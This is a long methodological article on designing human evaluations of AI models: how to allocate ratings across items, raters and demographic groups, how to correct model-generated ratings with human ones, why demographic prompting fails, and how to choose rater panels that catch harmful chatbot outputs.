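Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) found that, for comparing systems, rating a set of documents once each consistently gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice each. For *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, they collected nearly 140,000 ratings of machine translations from 13 professional translators. They simulated many smaller studies and checked how often a second study agreed with the direction of every significant difference in the first.

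*Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves a related result for choosing the more accurate of two yes-or-no classifiers. Suppose one classifier is right on 80% of items and the other on 70%, and each rating is right 80% of the time. The classifiers agree with a single rating on 68% and 62% of items, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 6. A majority of three ratings is right about 90% of the time, which raises the gap to 7.9 points. For the same money, however, single ratings cover three times as many items and reduce the standard error by a factor of 1.7. Relative to its standard error, the gap is then about 1.3 times as large as with majority votes. The argument assumes that every item has a correct answer.

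In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) examined items on which people disagree. They fitted a simulator to several datasets, including DICES. In each simulation, model A's answers followed the same distribution as the human ratings, while model B's distribution for each item was partly random. They then calculated a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference between the models at least as large as the one observed if the models were equally good. They compared budgets of 100 to 50,000 ratings, with 1 to 500 ratings per item.

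The best design depended on the measure. Accuracy measures whether a model matches the most common human answer. Total variation adds up the differences between the model's and the people's shares for each possible answer, so it measures whether the model reproduces the spread of opinion. For models whose distributions differ by a 30% random component, the paper's 2025 preprint gives the smallest budget at which each measure reached a p-value of 0.05, and the number of ratings per item that worked best at that budget.

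| Dataset | Accuracy: budget | Accuracy: ratings per item | Spread: budget | Spread: ratings per item | Spread: items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 | about 8 |
| DICES | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 | about 6 |
| D3code (offensive language, 21 countries) | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 | about 7 |

One rating per item is usually enough for accuracy because errors average out over many items. One exception was a 12-option question about tweets, where 100 ratings per item worked best, probably because a single rating is weak evidence of which answer is most common. One rating per item also cannot show the spread of opinion, since an item that half of people would flag looks as if either everyone or no one would flag it.

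*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) offers a further explanation. Extra ratings make each item's score steadier. This does little for a measure that only counts which model came closer on each item, because a small change in score seldom changes which model is closer, whereas any change affects a measure that uses the size of each error.

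In *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026), Korn and Welty, two members of the *Forest vs Tree* team, recommend more items for majority-vote accuracy and often more than ten raters per item for capturing the range of opinion. They say around 1,000 ratings can be enough. The advice on ratings per item is well supported. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) similarly found that when training models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, about ten raters per item gave most of the improvement in matching the spread of answers. Identifying the items on which people disagree took 20 to 50.

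The figure of 1,000 ratings needs more caution, because the designs that measured spread with the fewest ratings used only six to eight items (last column of the table). That can work in the simulator, where the same rule makes model B worse on every item. A real chatbot may fail only on medical questions or jokes about one religion, and eight conversations could easily miss both.

The 2024 and 2026 findings therefore conflict less than they seem to. Both favour more items when the aim is to find which system is better on average. Translation also suits single ratings unusually well, because Riley and colleagues used trained experts who marked errors under a fixed scheme. They recommend giving the same rater all systems' translations of a document, so that the rater's harshness affects every system alike. This roughly doubled the stability of the English-to-German rankings. They warn that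 their advice may not apply to raters without such training, and they did not try to measure the spread of opinion.

### Following the same raters across items

The simulator in *Forest vs Tree* draws new ratings for every item, as if each rater rated only one item. A follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, May 2026), removes this assumption. It resamples real ratings in two ways, either drawing new raters for each item or keeping the same raters across items.

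On DICES, with 5,000 ratings and 30% of model B's answers altered at random, keeping the same raters across items instead of drawing new ones for each item raised the p-value for accuracy from 0.019 to 0.045, just under the 0.05 threshold. With 20% of the answers altered, accuracy reached significance at 25,000 ratings with new raters for each item, but did not reach it even at 50,000 with the same raters.

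The effect was larger on the toxicity data, where the same people had rated batches of 20 comments. For four of eight measures, including accuracy and recall, the required budget rose fivefold, from 500 to 2,500 ratings. The team tested only budgets of 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500, so the true increase could be anywhere from twofold to tenfold. Each comment had only about five raters, so larger simulated panels contained copies of the same people's ratings.

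The follow-up also found that 40 ratings per item worked best for accuracy on DICES, whereas *Forest vs Tree* found that one was best. This may be because the two studies made model B worse in different ways, one by changing the distribution for each item and the other by changing individual answers. A developer should therefore simulate the errors it expects from its own models before settling on one rating per item.

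### Adding social groups

These studies treat raters as a single pool. If the developer wants every group to rate every item, the number of ratings needed is multiplied by the number of groups. With one rater per group on each item, 1,000 items need 3,000 ratings for three groups and 30,000 for the 30 combinations of traits in DIVE.

One rating per group on each item is enough to estimate each group's average over many items, provided that many different people supply the ratings. Estimating a group's view of a single item takes more raters. A standard error of 10 points can require 25 raters per group, in which case 3,000 ratings would cover only 40 items for three groups. A developer who needs reliable group estimates for single items therefore has to choose those items carefully.

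### Showing each item to only some groups

A developer can save money with an *incomplete design*, in which each rater or group sees only some of the items. Within a group, this loses little information. In *AffectCity* (2026), a study of how people perceive buildings, 85 participants each rated about 15 of 86 façades, for a total of 1,275 ratings, and every façade still received at least 12. The design suits studies meant to measure the items more than the individual raters.

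Leaving out whole groups loses more. Suppose a developer has 900 items and three groups of raters. The developer assigns items to groups at random, and two people from each chosen group rate each item.

| Groups that see each item | Ratings | Average flag rate of each group | Variation in the gap between two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 5,400 | From 900 items | From 900 shared items |
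| Two of the three | 3,600 | From 600 items | From 300 shared items |
| One of the three | 1,800 | From 300 items | Cannot be estimated |

Random assignment makes the groups' average ratings comparable even when groups see different items. But if no two groups share an item, the developer cannot detect differences between groups on individual items that cancel out in the averages.

Two raters per group are enough to measure differences between two groups' flag rates across many items. For each shared item, the developer forms two pairs, each with one rater from each group, and subtracts the second group's rating from the first's within each pair. On average, the product of the two results equals the squared gap between the groups' flag rates. With only one rater per group, the squared difference would also include disagreement within the groups.

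The groups also need to rate enough of the same items. In the English–German part of their study, Riley and colleagues rotated seven translators through overlapping sets of three. In the English–Chinese part, two sets of three translators rated separate documents, so a difference in average scores between the sets could come from the translators or the documents. If group A shares items with group B, and B shares items with group C, a developer can estimate the average gap in scores between A and C by adding the A–B and B–C gaps. This assumes that the gaps are the same on both sets of items, and it doesn't identify the items on which A and C disagree.

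Rescaling scores is a risky way to deal with harsh raters in an incomplete design. Riley and colleagues weakly recommend subtracting each rater's average score and dividing by that rater's standard deviation. This can make a ranking of systems steadier, but it would erase the differences between social groups. In the three-group example, A's 10% and C's 50% would both become zero. A regression can adjust for individual harshness and keep the group differences if it includes group membership and a baseline for each rater and each item, like the baselines Maurer and colleagues used.

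The developer could also increase the overlap between groups without collecting more ratings. Instead of showing every item to two groups, it could show 450 items to all three groups and divide the other 450 equally among them. The total is still 3,600 ratings and each group still sees 600 items, but every pair of groups now shares 450 items instead of 300. Under either plan, group C never sees 300 of the 900 items, so the developer will miss any harm in them that only members of C would notice.

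## Adjusting the allocation as ratings arrive

Neyman allocation depends on how much ratings vary within each group, which a developer can learn only by collecting ratings. The developer can estimate this variation in a small pilot or keep updating the allocation throughout the project. With either approach, chance patterns in the first few ratings can lead the developer to collect too many of the later ratings from some groups and too few from others.

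### Estimating the spread in a pilot

The simplest design is to run a pilot, calculate each group's standard deviation and put the results into the Neyman formula as if they were exact. In the three-group example, a proportional pilot of 100 people includes five members of C. The probability that all five give the same answer is 0.5⁵ + 0.5⁵, or 1 in 16. If they do, their standard deviation is zero, so the formula gives C no further ratings and the developer would conclude that either nobody or everybody in C would flag the item. Either conclusion is wrong by 50 points, which moves the population estimate by 2.5 points. Averaged over all possible pilots, this risk alone adds about a third to the squared error of proportional allocation, whereas Neyman allocation with the correct standard deviations would reduce that error by only 4%.

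The formula can also undersample large groups. Only 10% of A would flag the item, so if the pilot takes ten people from each group, there is a 35% chance that all ten from A agree. The formula would then allocate no further ratings to A, which makes up 80% of the population.

In *When and How to Pilot*, Yamin (2026) studies the same problem in experiments that divide people between a treatment and a control. He compared several rules for using a pilot in simulations based on four field experiments. With a pilot of 30, the plug-in rule had an infinite average loss in six of nine cases, because it sometimes left the treatment or the control with no observations. In a stratified design, where the loss was finite, the variance was on average 72% above the minimum. Ignoring the pilot left the variance at most 5.6% above the minimum in any of the designs.

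Even without such failures, a small pilot may not be worth following. *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* (Cai and Rafi, 2022) calculates when the plug-in rule does worse than an equal split for normally distributed outcomes. With a pilot of 20, it does worse whenever the ratio of the two standard deviations is between 0.70 and 1.43. With a pilot of 50, the range is 0.81 to 1.23. If between 20% and 80% of each group would flag an item, the ratio is always between 0.80 and 1.25, so an equal split would nearly always do better. Flags are not normally distributed, so these limits are only a guide. A pilot measures the spread more accurately in evenly split groups than in groups that rarely flag anything.

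A minimum number of ratings for each group prevents the worst outcomes. Yamin objects that any fixed minimum is arbitrary, since it offers the same protection however much the pilot has revealed. He proposes instead to calculate a confidence interval for each standard deviation and use its midpoint in the formula. Five identical ratings are compatible with a flag rate up to 52 percentage points from the observed one, and so with any standard deviation from 0 to 0.5. Using the midpoint of 0.25 in the three-group example would still give C about 40 of the 1,000 ratings. In Yamin's simulations, his rule never did more than 0.09 percentage points worse than ignoring the pilot. With a pilot of 500, it captured 47% of the possible gain in the stratified design, compared with 31% for the plug-in rule.

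Yamin also suggests a pilot of about n^(2/3) observations, or 100 of 1,000. For rating a single item, the possible gain is so small that proportional allocation with a minimum for each group is a sensible alternative to his rule.

### Choosing a group after every rating

The developer can choose the next rater's group after each rating instead of fixing the allocation after a pilot. *An active learning framework for multi-group mean estimation* (Aznag, Cummings and Elmachtoub, 2025) proposes a method for this called Variance-UCB. After every rating, it calculates an upper confidence bound for each group's standard deviation, a value that the true standard deviation probably does not exceed. A group with only a few ratings has a high bound even if those ratings agree, so the method keeps choosing raters from that group until the agreement is well established.

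The method's rule for choosing the next group depends on the target. To minimise the sum of the variances of the group estimates, it picks the group with the highest ratio of bound to ratings so far, which moves the number of ratings per group towards proportionality with Sₕ. To minimise the largest variance, it squares the bound before dividing, which moves the numbers towards proportionality with Sₕ². In the three-group example, minimising the largest variance requires 164 ratings from A, 382 from B and 454 from C. Each group's estimated flag rate then has a standard error of 2.3 points, but the standard error of the population estimate is 1.9 points, compared with 1.08 under proportional allocation.

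Aznag and colleagues prove limits on how far the method falls short of an allocation based on the true standard deviations. With T ratings, the relative excess over the minimum shrinks roughly as log T ÷ T for the sum of variances and as the square root of that for the largest variance. These guarantees are weak when there are few ratings. With 1,000 ratings and three groups, the main term of the guarantee for the largest variance allows it to be more than twice its minimum. Equal allocation exceeds the minimum by only 36% in the three-group example, and the guarantee takes about 14,000 ratings to become that tight. The method may do much better in practice than its guarantee.

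Unless the groups' spreads differ greatly, no other method can have a much better guarantee. Aznag, Cummings and Elmachtoub (2026) show this in *A Complexity Measure for Active Learning in Multi-group Mean Estimation* by proving a lower limit on the excess that nearly matches the earlier guarantee. When the spreads do differ greatly, a better method or a tighter proof may be possible.

*Near-Exponential Savings for Mean Estimation with Active Learning* (Morimoto, Goldin and Ho, 2025) adapts Variance-UCB to estimate the population average by multiplying each group's standard deviation by its population share. The method first splits a fixed part of the budget equally among the groups. This warm start matters for the proof because the guarantee for the adaptive part holds only for large budgets. The paper shows that, up to logarithmic factors, the squared error is at most on the order of the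 average within-group variance divided by the number of ratings. Proportional allocation already achieves this bound without the logarithmic factors, so the guarantee mainly shows that adapting does little harm.

The near-exponential savings in the paper's title come from a second method, PartiBandits, which also learns how to divide the population into strata. The savings depend on how well the available information predicts individual answers. In the three-group example, the best prediction from group membership is that nobody will flag the item. This is wrong 15% of the time, so the error bound is no better than that of a simple random sample. Demographic traits predict individual safety ratings poorly, so they are unlikely to produce savings that large.

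*Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks* (van der Meer, Falk and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier approach that chooses individual raters instead of groups. It requests ratings in batches to train a small language model, choosing the items first and then one rater for each. One strategy picks the rater who has most often given whichever label is rarest so far. Another picks the rater whose previous items differ most from the new one, and a third picks the rater whose rating history is least like those of the other available raters.

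On DICES-990, the best combination used 38% fewer ratings than training on the full dataset, but choosing raters at random used 37% fewer, so nearly all the saving came from not collecting all 70 or so ratings of every item. The choice of rater did affect whose views the model learned, since the third strategy improved predictions for the worst-served tenth of raters but worsened predictions of the overall distribution of answers. Van der Meer and colleagues found little saving on a dataset of tweets with about four ratings each, and concluded that the approach needs a large, diverse pool of raters.

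### Correcting model ratings with a few human ones

A language model can rate thousands of items for the price of a few human ratings, but its ratings may be systematically wrong. A developer can have the model rate everything and use human ratings of a random subset to estimate and remove the average error.

Suppose there are N pairs of an item and a rater from some group. Write ŷᵢ for the model's prediction of the rating, yᵢ for the human rating and πᵢ for the probability that the developer collects it. Let zᵢ be 1 if the developer does collect it and 0 otherwise. The estimate of the group's average, as Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) give it in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, is

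(1 ÷ N) × Σ [ŷᵢ + (zᵢ ÷ πᵢ) × (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)].

The average of zᵢ ÷ πᵢ is 1, so on average the second term replaces the model's rating with the human one. The estimate is therefore unbiased however bad the model is, although a bad model makes it noisy. If the developer collects every human rating with the same probability π, the variance is

(1 ÷ N) × (S² − U + U ÷ π),

where S² is the variance of the human ratings and U is the model's mean squared error.

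Suppose half of a group's ratings are flags, and the developer has model ratings for 1,000 pairs and human ratings for 200 of them. The human ratings alone give a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, combining the model and human ratings lowers the standard error to 2.5 points, the same as 385 human ratings would give. If the model is wrong 40% of the time, the combined estimate has a standard error of 4.3 points, and the developer would do better to use the human ratings alone.

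In general, the model helps only if U is smaller than S². This condition is hard to meet for a group that mostly agrees. If a group flags 10% of items, S² is 0.09, so a model that gives yes-or-no answers must be wrong less than 9% of the time. A model that never flags anything is wrong 10% of the time, which is too often. Many versions of the estimator therefore multiply the model's ratings by a factor chosen from the data, which limits the damage from a poor model.

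Angelopoulos and colleagues also work out how to divide money between the two kinds of rating. If a model rating costs c and a human rating costs C, the best share of items for humans to rate is

√[(c ÷ C) × U ÷ (S² − U)],

unless U is nearly as large as S² or larger, in which case humans should rate everything. With S² = 0.25, U = 0.10, a human price of $1 and a model price of 1 cent, the share is about 8%. A budget of $1,000 then buys model ratings of about 10,900 items and human ratings of about 890 of them. The variance is half that of 1,000 human ratings alone.

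In a test on chatbot comparisons, the team reached a given precision for about 40% of the usual cost. But the expensive rater in that test was another model, so the result is little evidence that the method saves human work. On a question-answering dataset with human labels, combining human and model ratings still helped, but collecting more human ratings where the model's confidence seemed low did little better than collecting them at the same rate everywhere.

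### Sending human raters where the model is wrong

Once a model has rated everything, human ratings are needed only to correct it, so their best allocation depends on the model's error instead of the spread of opinion. If Uₕ is the model's mean squared error in group h, more human ratings can reduce only the part of the population estimate's variance that equals the sum of Wₕ²Uₕ ÷ nₕ. This sum has the same form as the variance of a stratified mean, with Uₕ in place of Sₕ², so the best number of human ratings from each group is proportional to Wₕ√Uₕ.

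Suppose two groups of equal size flag 50% and 20% of items. Their standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.4, so Neyman allocation splits the human ratings 5 to 4 in favour of the first group. If the model is wrong on 4% of the first group's ratings and 9% of the second's, the split should instead follow the square roots of these error rates, 0.2 and 0.3. The second group then gets three ratings for every two from the first, even though its members agree with each other more.

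Perspective-Driven Inference, the method that Mehrotra and colleagues used to correct GPT-5.2's ratings, estimates where the errors are as human ratings arrive. In the main tests, the team had 1,000 human ratings for each of two tasks and simulated a budget of 200. It first collected 100 at random and trained a second model to predict GPT-5.2's squared error from a rater's demographic traits. It then collected the rest in three batches, favouring raters for whom the predicted error was high, and updated the predictions after each batch. The comparison method corrected GPT-5.2's ratings in the same way but chose all 200 human ratings at random. The table gives averages over 20 trials, with errors in percentage points.

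| Task and age group | Human ratings, random | Human ratings, adaptive | Error, random | Error, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness, 18–34 | 106.8 | 105.0 | 2.93 | 5.51 |
| Politeness, 35–49 | 84.0 | 82.9 | 2.49 | 4.58 |
| Politeness, 50 and over | 9.2 | 12.2 | 13.63 | 11.23 |
| Politeness, average of groups | | | 6.35 | 7.10 |
| Offensiveness, 18–34 | 87.0 | 85.1 | 2.38 | 7.31 |
| Offensiveness, 35–49 | 91.4 | 89.2 | 3.57 | 5.57 |
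| Offensiveness, 50 and over | 21.6 | 25.8 | 5.64 | 5.24 |
| Offensiveness, average of groups | | | 3.86 | 6.04 |

The method helped the oldest group, which the model predicted worst, but increased the average error on both tasks. Mehrotra and colleagues accept this trade-off and present the method as a way to improve estimates for particular groups.

The harm to younger raters is better established than the benefit to older ones. With 20 trials, each average error is uncertain by roughly 17% of its value, so the drop from 13.63 to 11.23 for older raters could easily be due to chance. The rise from 2.38 to 7.31 for younger raters is much too large for that. The number of ratings can't explain the rise either, since the youngest group lost only about 2% of its ratings. The likely cause is that the method weights ratings unequally, which makes an average noisier. It gives raters within an age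 group different chances of selection, depending on traits such as gender and education, and then weights their ratings by the inverse of those chances.

The adaptive method does not always favour small groups. On offensiveness, it reduced the average number of ratings by Black raters from 9.0 to 6.8.

In simulations where one group made up 90% of the data and another 10%, the method helped the small group most when that group made up less than 10% of the data and the model's error rate on it was more than 20 points higher. Mehrotra and colleagues describe the effect of the budget inconsistently. In one passage they write that the method needs human ratings for at least 20% of the data, and in another that its advantage is greatest when the budget is small.

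The team also looked for conditions that would suit the adaptive method in three more datasets, using the open model gpt-oss-120b. After correction for the number of tests, the model's error rate did not differ significantly between groups in any of them. In one, Muslim immigrants in the UK and other people rated tweets about Brexit. One group labelled 21% of its ratings as hate speech and the other 5%, but the model was wrong about equally often for both, so the team did not try the method there. On a sarcasm dataset, where the differences in error were largest, the method raised the number of ratings from Black raters from 22.9 to 31.7. The error for this group fell only from 8.67 to 8.21 points, and the average error across ethnic groups rose from 8.59 to 9.51. A developer should check the first random batch for differences in the model's error between groups before using an adaptive method.

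### Squared error or its square root

Mehrotra and colleagues make each rater's chance of selection proportional to the predicted squared error, whereas Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the best chance is proportional to its square root, capped at 1. For estimating the overall average, using the squared error instead of its square root loses the entire benefit of the best rule. The part of the variance that depends on the sampling rule is the average, across points, of the squared error divided by the chance of selection.

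| Sampling rule | Average of u ÷ π |
|---|---|
| Same chance for everyone | average of u, divided by b |
| In proportion to u | average of u, divided by b |
| In proportion to √u | square of the average of √u, divided by b |

The second rule sets π to b × u ÷ (average of u), so u cancels and this part of the variance is the same as under random sampling. If the model's squared error is 0.05 for 90% of the data and 0.20 for the other 10%, using the square root instead of the squared error lowers this part of the variance by 7%. Predicted errors are never exact, so the second rule will often do worse than random sampling.

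However, the team wanted averages for each group, and squared error could be right if the aim is to minimise the largest variance among the groups. For that aim, the number of human ratings from each group should be proportional to Uₕ, just as it is proportional to Sₕ² when there is no model. But the method sets each person's chance of selection in proportion to squared error, so the number of ratings from a group also depends on how many of its members are in the data. A group that makes up 5% of the data receives few ratings unless its error is very large. The rule therefore does not minimise the largest variance either, which helps to explain why the number of politeness ratings from people aged 50 and over rose by only three.

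Simply setting a minimum number of ratings per group would probably have worked better. With 30 ratings instead of 9, the oldest group's error on politeness should fall from 13.6 to about 7.5 points, since chance error shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings. The other groups would lose about a tenth of their ratings, which should increase their errors by around 6%.

### Asking a model to stand in for a missing group

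When the pool has no raters from a group, a developer might tell a model to answer as a member of that group, which is called demographic prompting. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini tested this practice in *LLM-as-a-Demographic* in September 2026. They had 23 open-weight models of 4 to 70 billion parameters rate texts for politeness, intimacy and offensiveness, with and without a demographic profile in the prompt. They then compared the probabilities each model gave to the five possible answers with the answers of real raters from the group.

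Without a profile, all the models matched White and college-educated raters best. In models trained to follow instructions, adding a profile brought the ratings slightly closer to those of White raters and men but moved them away from those of Black raters, Asian raters and women. The match worsened most on offensiveness. Telling a model to answer as a Black person lowered its match with Black raters by 0.074 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, and a profile of a Black woman lowered the match by 0.087. Larger models also had this problem. In models without instruction training, however, profiles improved the match on average for every group.

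The models seem to have relied on exaggerated differences between groups. With ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters scored offensiveness 0.052 above the average for all raters, but their profile raised the models' scores by 0.080. Women scored it only 0.003 above the average, but their profile raised the models' scores by 0.039. On politeness, Asian raters scored below the average, but their profile raised the models' scores.

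These results come from fairly small open models. Each text also had only about six human ratings, so the comparison for any one group and text is rough. Mehrotra and colleagues found similar problems in larger commercial models. On offensiveness, GPT-5.2 missed the average rating of people aged 50 and over by 28 points when told to answer as such a person, and by 25 points when given ten example ratings instead. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the average error over all groups was 48 points with a profile and 5 with examples. Newer models may do better, but a developer can't check this for a given group without ratings from its members.

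The correction formula does not solve the problem, because it requires every rater to have some chance of rating every item. If the developer collects no ratings from a group, the developer cannot tell from the data how wrong the model is about that group. Occhipinti and colleagues advise against using demographic prompts as a substitute for recruiting raters.

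## Choosing raters to find harms

Finding harms takes fewer ratings than estimating a flag rate (how many people object to an item), since one person who notices a problem is enough to send the item for review. This changes the formula for the best mix of raters, and that mix can be very different from a representative sample.

Call the people who rate one item its *panel*. A panel *catches* an item if at least one of its members flags it.

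### The chance of a catch

Suppose the panel includes nₕ randomly chosen members of group h, and a share pₕ of that group would flag the item. Each of them misses it with probability 1 − pₕ. If the raters work independently, the probability that everyone misses it is the product of these chances, so

probability of a catch = 1 − the product over all groups of (1 − pₕ)^nₕ.

In the three-group example, a person drawn at random from the population misses the item with probability 0.85. Five people drawn this way all miss it with probability 0.85⁵, or 0.44, so there is a 56% chance that at least one of them catches it. With five members of group C, that chance is 97%.

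| Source of raters | Flag rate | Chance that five raters catch the item | Raters needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% | 41% | 29 |
| Whole population | 15% | 56% | 19 |
| Group B | 30% | 83% | 9 |
| Group C | 50% | 97% | 5 |

### The best panel for a known harm

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

−ln(probability of a miss) = Σ nₕ × [−ln(1 − pₕ)].

Each rater from group h adds −ln(1 − pₕ), which is 0.11 for A, 0.36 for B and 0.69 for C. The tenth rater from a group adds as much as the first, so the developer should spend the whole budget on the group whose raters add the most per dollar. In estimation, by contrast, each extra rating from the same group adds less than the one before.

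If all ratings cost the same, C is the best group. If a rating from C costs $4 and any other rating costs $1, C adds only 0.17 per dollar and B becomes the best choice. With $20, the developer can hire five members of C and catch the item 97% of the time, or 20 members of B and catch it 99.9% of the time. C is a better choice than B only if its ratings cost less than 1.9 times as much.

The formula does not include a group's share of the population, and agreement within a group is now a reason to choose raters from it. If 95% of group C would flag the item, Neyman allocation takes very few raters from C, but a developer looking for harms would choose C first and need only one rater for a 95% chance of having the item flagged.

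### Why uncertainty restores variety

A developer seldom knows in advance which harm an item contains. Suppose each item contains one of two equally likely harms. Half of group A would notice the first harm, half of group B would notice the second, and nobody else would notice either one. Four raters from group A would have a 94% chance of catching the first harm and no chance of catching the second, so they would catch 47% of the items. Two raters from each group would catch 75% of the items, whichever harm they contained.

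In general, the developer should minimise the average chance of a miss, weighting each possible harm by its probability. Taking the logarithm no longer separates the groups, because the average is a sum of products. A second rater from the same group helps less than the first, since the second matters only if the first has missed a harm that this group can see. In the example, an even split is best until one harm is twice as likely as the other. The best split is three to one when the harm is between two and eight times as likely, and all four raters should come from one group only when it is more than eight times as likely.

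Averages from a pilot can also overstate how many harms a panel would catch. Suppose members of C flag jokes about C 50% of the time on average, but half the jokes are blatant ones that 90% of the group would flag and half are subtle ones that 10% would flag. Five members of C would catch about 70% of these jokes, while an estimate based on the 50% average would be 97%. Other groups, or members of C with different experiences, might notice the subtle ones more often.

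### A simulated test on chatbot conversations

*Diversity-Aware Annotation for Conversational AI Safety* (Parrish, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2024) was the first test of targeted panels. It simulates the method using 120 existing ratings of each of the 350 conversations in DICES-350. Each conversation has one or more of 25 labels for the type of harm it might contain, such as racial, political or health-related harm.

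In each of 1,000 runs, the team drew 50 conversations as a pilot and used all 120 ratings of each. For each type of harm, it found the demographic group that had flagged those conversations most often. It then gave each of the other 300 conversations a panel of five raters, with at least three from the group most sensitive to the conversation's type of harm and the rest drawn at random. The comparison panels had five random raters from the same pool. A conversation counted as truly unsafe if at least 10% of the 120 raters had flagged it. An appendix repeats the test with a threshold of 15%.

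| Measure | 10% threshold | 15% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations counted as unsafe | 92% | 80% |
| Recall, random panels | 79.5% | 83.9% |
| Recall, targeted panels | 83.0% | 87.1% |
| Precision, random panels | 96.5% | 88.8% |
| Precision, targeted panels | 96.3% | 88.3% |

With the 10% threshold, targeting caught about 230 unsafe conversations out of 300 instead of 220, and recall improved in 84.6% of the runs. Parrish and colleagues conclude that the method finds more harms without lowering precision.

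Precision could hardly have fallen, because 92% of the conversations are unsafe and even a panel that flagged every conversation would have a precision of 92%. The share of safe conversations that panels wrongly flagged is more informative, and it rose from about 35% to 38%. If the same rates applied to 1,000 conversations of which only 50 were unsafe, targeting would catch about two more unsafe conversations and raise about 30 more false alarms. The figure of 30 may be too high, since ordinary safe conversations would probably attract fewer flags than the provocative ones in DICES, but a developer who screens everyday outputs should still expect many more false alarms for each extra unsafe conversation caught than the table suggests.

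The same 120 people also defined the truth, chose the sensitive groups and supplied the panels. Any group that flags readily will raise recall under this definition, whether or not its judgement is good. A group may also have looked sensitive in the pilot because it contained a few harsh individuals, who then sat on the panels. New recruits from that group might flag less. The pilot also gave little information about rare harms. Fourteen of the 25 types apply to 3% of the conversations or fewer, so a pilot of 50 conversations has at most one or two examples of each on average, and may have none.

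Adding random raters would have achieved the same recall with far fewer ratings. At least 10% of the pool flagged each unsafe conversation, so each additional random rater catches at least a tenth of those that the others miss. Random panels of five missed 20.5%, so panels of seven would miss at most 16.6%, for a recall of at least 83.4%. The two extra raters would need 600 ratings for the 300 conversations, compared with the 6,000 ratings in the pilot.

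Parrish and colleagues compare a total of 7,500 ratings, which includes that pilot, with the 42,000 in the full dataset. But 7,500 ratings spread at random over the 300 test conversations would give each one 25 raters. Even a conversation that only 10% of people would flag would then have a 93% chance of being flagged at least once. However, a panel that large would also flag most of the safe conversations unless the developer required more than one flag.

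A pilot makes more sense for a large project. If targeting saves at most two ratings per item, a project needs at least 3,000 items to recover the 6,000 ratings used in a pilot. Fewer items could be enough for harms that only a small group sees, because random raters are much less useful for finding them. The test could not measure this because its definition of an unsafe item excluded any harm that fewer than 10% of the pool had noticed.

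### Later tests of targeted panels

Parrish and colleagues acknowledge that they used one dataset and recruited no new raters. No later study appears to have repeated the method with new raters, though several have tested parts of it.

The closest evidence comes from a simulation of small panels in DIVE, a dataset of AI-generated images. Rastogi and colleagues found that women flagged 9 to 14 more images than men in each category of harm, and also flagged most of the images that men did. White raters missed 17 images in the bias category that the other raters would usually flag. Raters trained in safety policy and two automatic classifiers also missed many bias cases, and all three judged 307 of the 450 bias images safe. These results support choosing raters by type of harm, but the panels averaged their scores, so a single worried rater could not trigger a flag. The researchers also chose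 the groups in advance instead of using a pilot to select them.

Van der Meer and colleagues let an algorithm choose raters, but they were training a model. Choosing raters at random saved almost as many ratings.

In *STAR*, a Google DeepMind project (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), 225 people tried to provoke a chatbot into breaking safety rules, producing 8,360 dialogues. When a dialogue attacked a demographic group, the team usually assigned it to raters from that group, but also collected some ratings from people outside it for comparison.

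| Rule | Outsiders who judged it broken | Group members who judged it broken | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 41% | 50% | below 0.01 |
| Stereotypes | 41% | 44% | 0.37 |

The detection formula gives a rough estimate of how much more a group member is worth paying than an outsider. For hate speech, the premium is up to about 30%, because −ln(1 − 0.50) is 1.3 times −ln(1 − 0.41). For stereotypes, it is 10% and could easily be zero. Only 17% of the dialogues had ratings from both members and outsiders, so some of the difference between the two groups could come from the dialogues they rated. The calculation also treats every flag as correct.

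### The case for raters from the targeted group

The argument for sending items about a group to its own members is that people who often face a certain kind of abuse learn to recognise it, including hints that outsiders overlook, and so flag harmful items that others pass. The argument also depends on their additional flags being mostly right, and on group membership being a good enough guide to who has this knowledge.

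Raters' explanations give some direct evidence that group members have special knowledge. Weidinger and colleagues found that members more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes, which outsiders tended to accept. Outsiders more often objected when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's offensive remark. Members and outsiders were partly looking for different things, which favours a mixed panel over one made up only of members.

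It is much less clear that members flag more overall. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) is an early large study in which three separate pools of Americans rated 25,500 news comments. The pools were African American raters, LGBTQ raters, and a control pool of people who identified as neither. Each comment received five ratings from each pool. The table gives each group's odds of applying a label relative to the control pool's.

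| Label | African American raters | LGBTQ raters |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 1.01 (not significant) | 1.04 |
| Identity attack | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| Insult | 0.94 | 1.08 |
| Threat | 1.40 | 1.22 |

Most of these differences are small, and African American raters were less likely than the control pool to call a comment an insult. But the figures cover all the comments, and the team chose only a third of those for mentioning the group in question, so the figures may understate how differently members judge comments about their own group. Comments that mentioned an identity made up 71% of those on which a group and the control pool disagreed strongly, compared with about half of those on which they did not disagree at all.

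Each group of raters flagged comments that the other did not. One comment described homosexuality as a deviation from normal behaviour, and all five LGBTQ raters but nobody in the control pool considered it toxic. When another commenter expressed fear for gay members of their family, four of the five control raters called the comment toxic and no LGBTQ rater did. Goyal and colleagues recommend using raters from the groups that a comment mentions, partly to avoid false alarms like the second.

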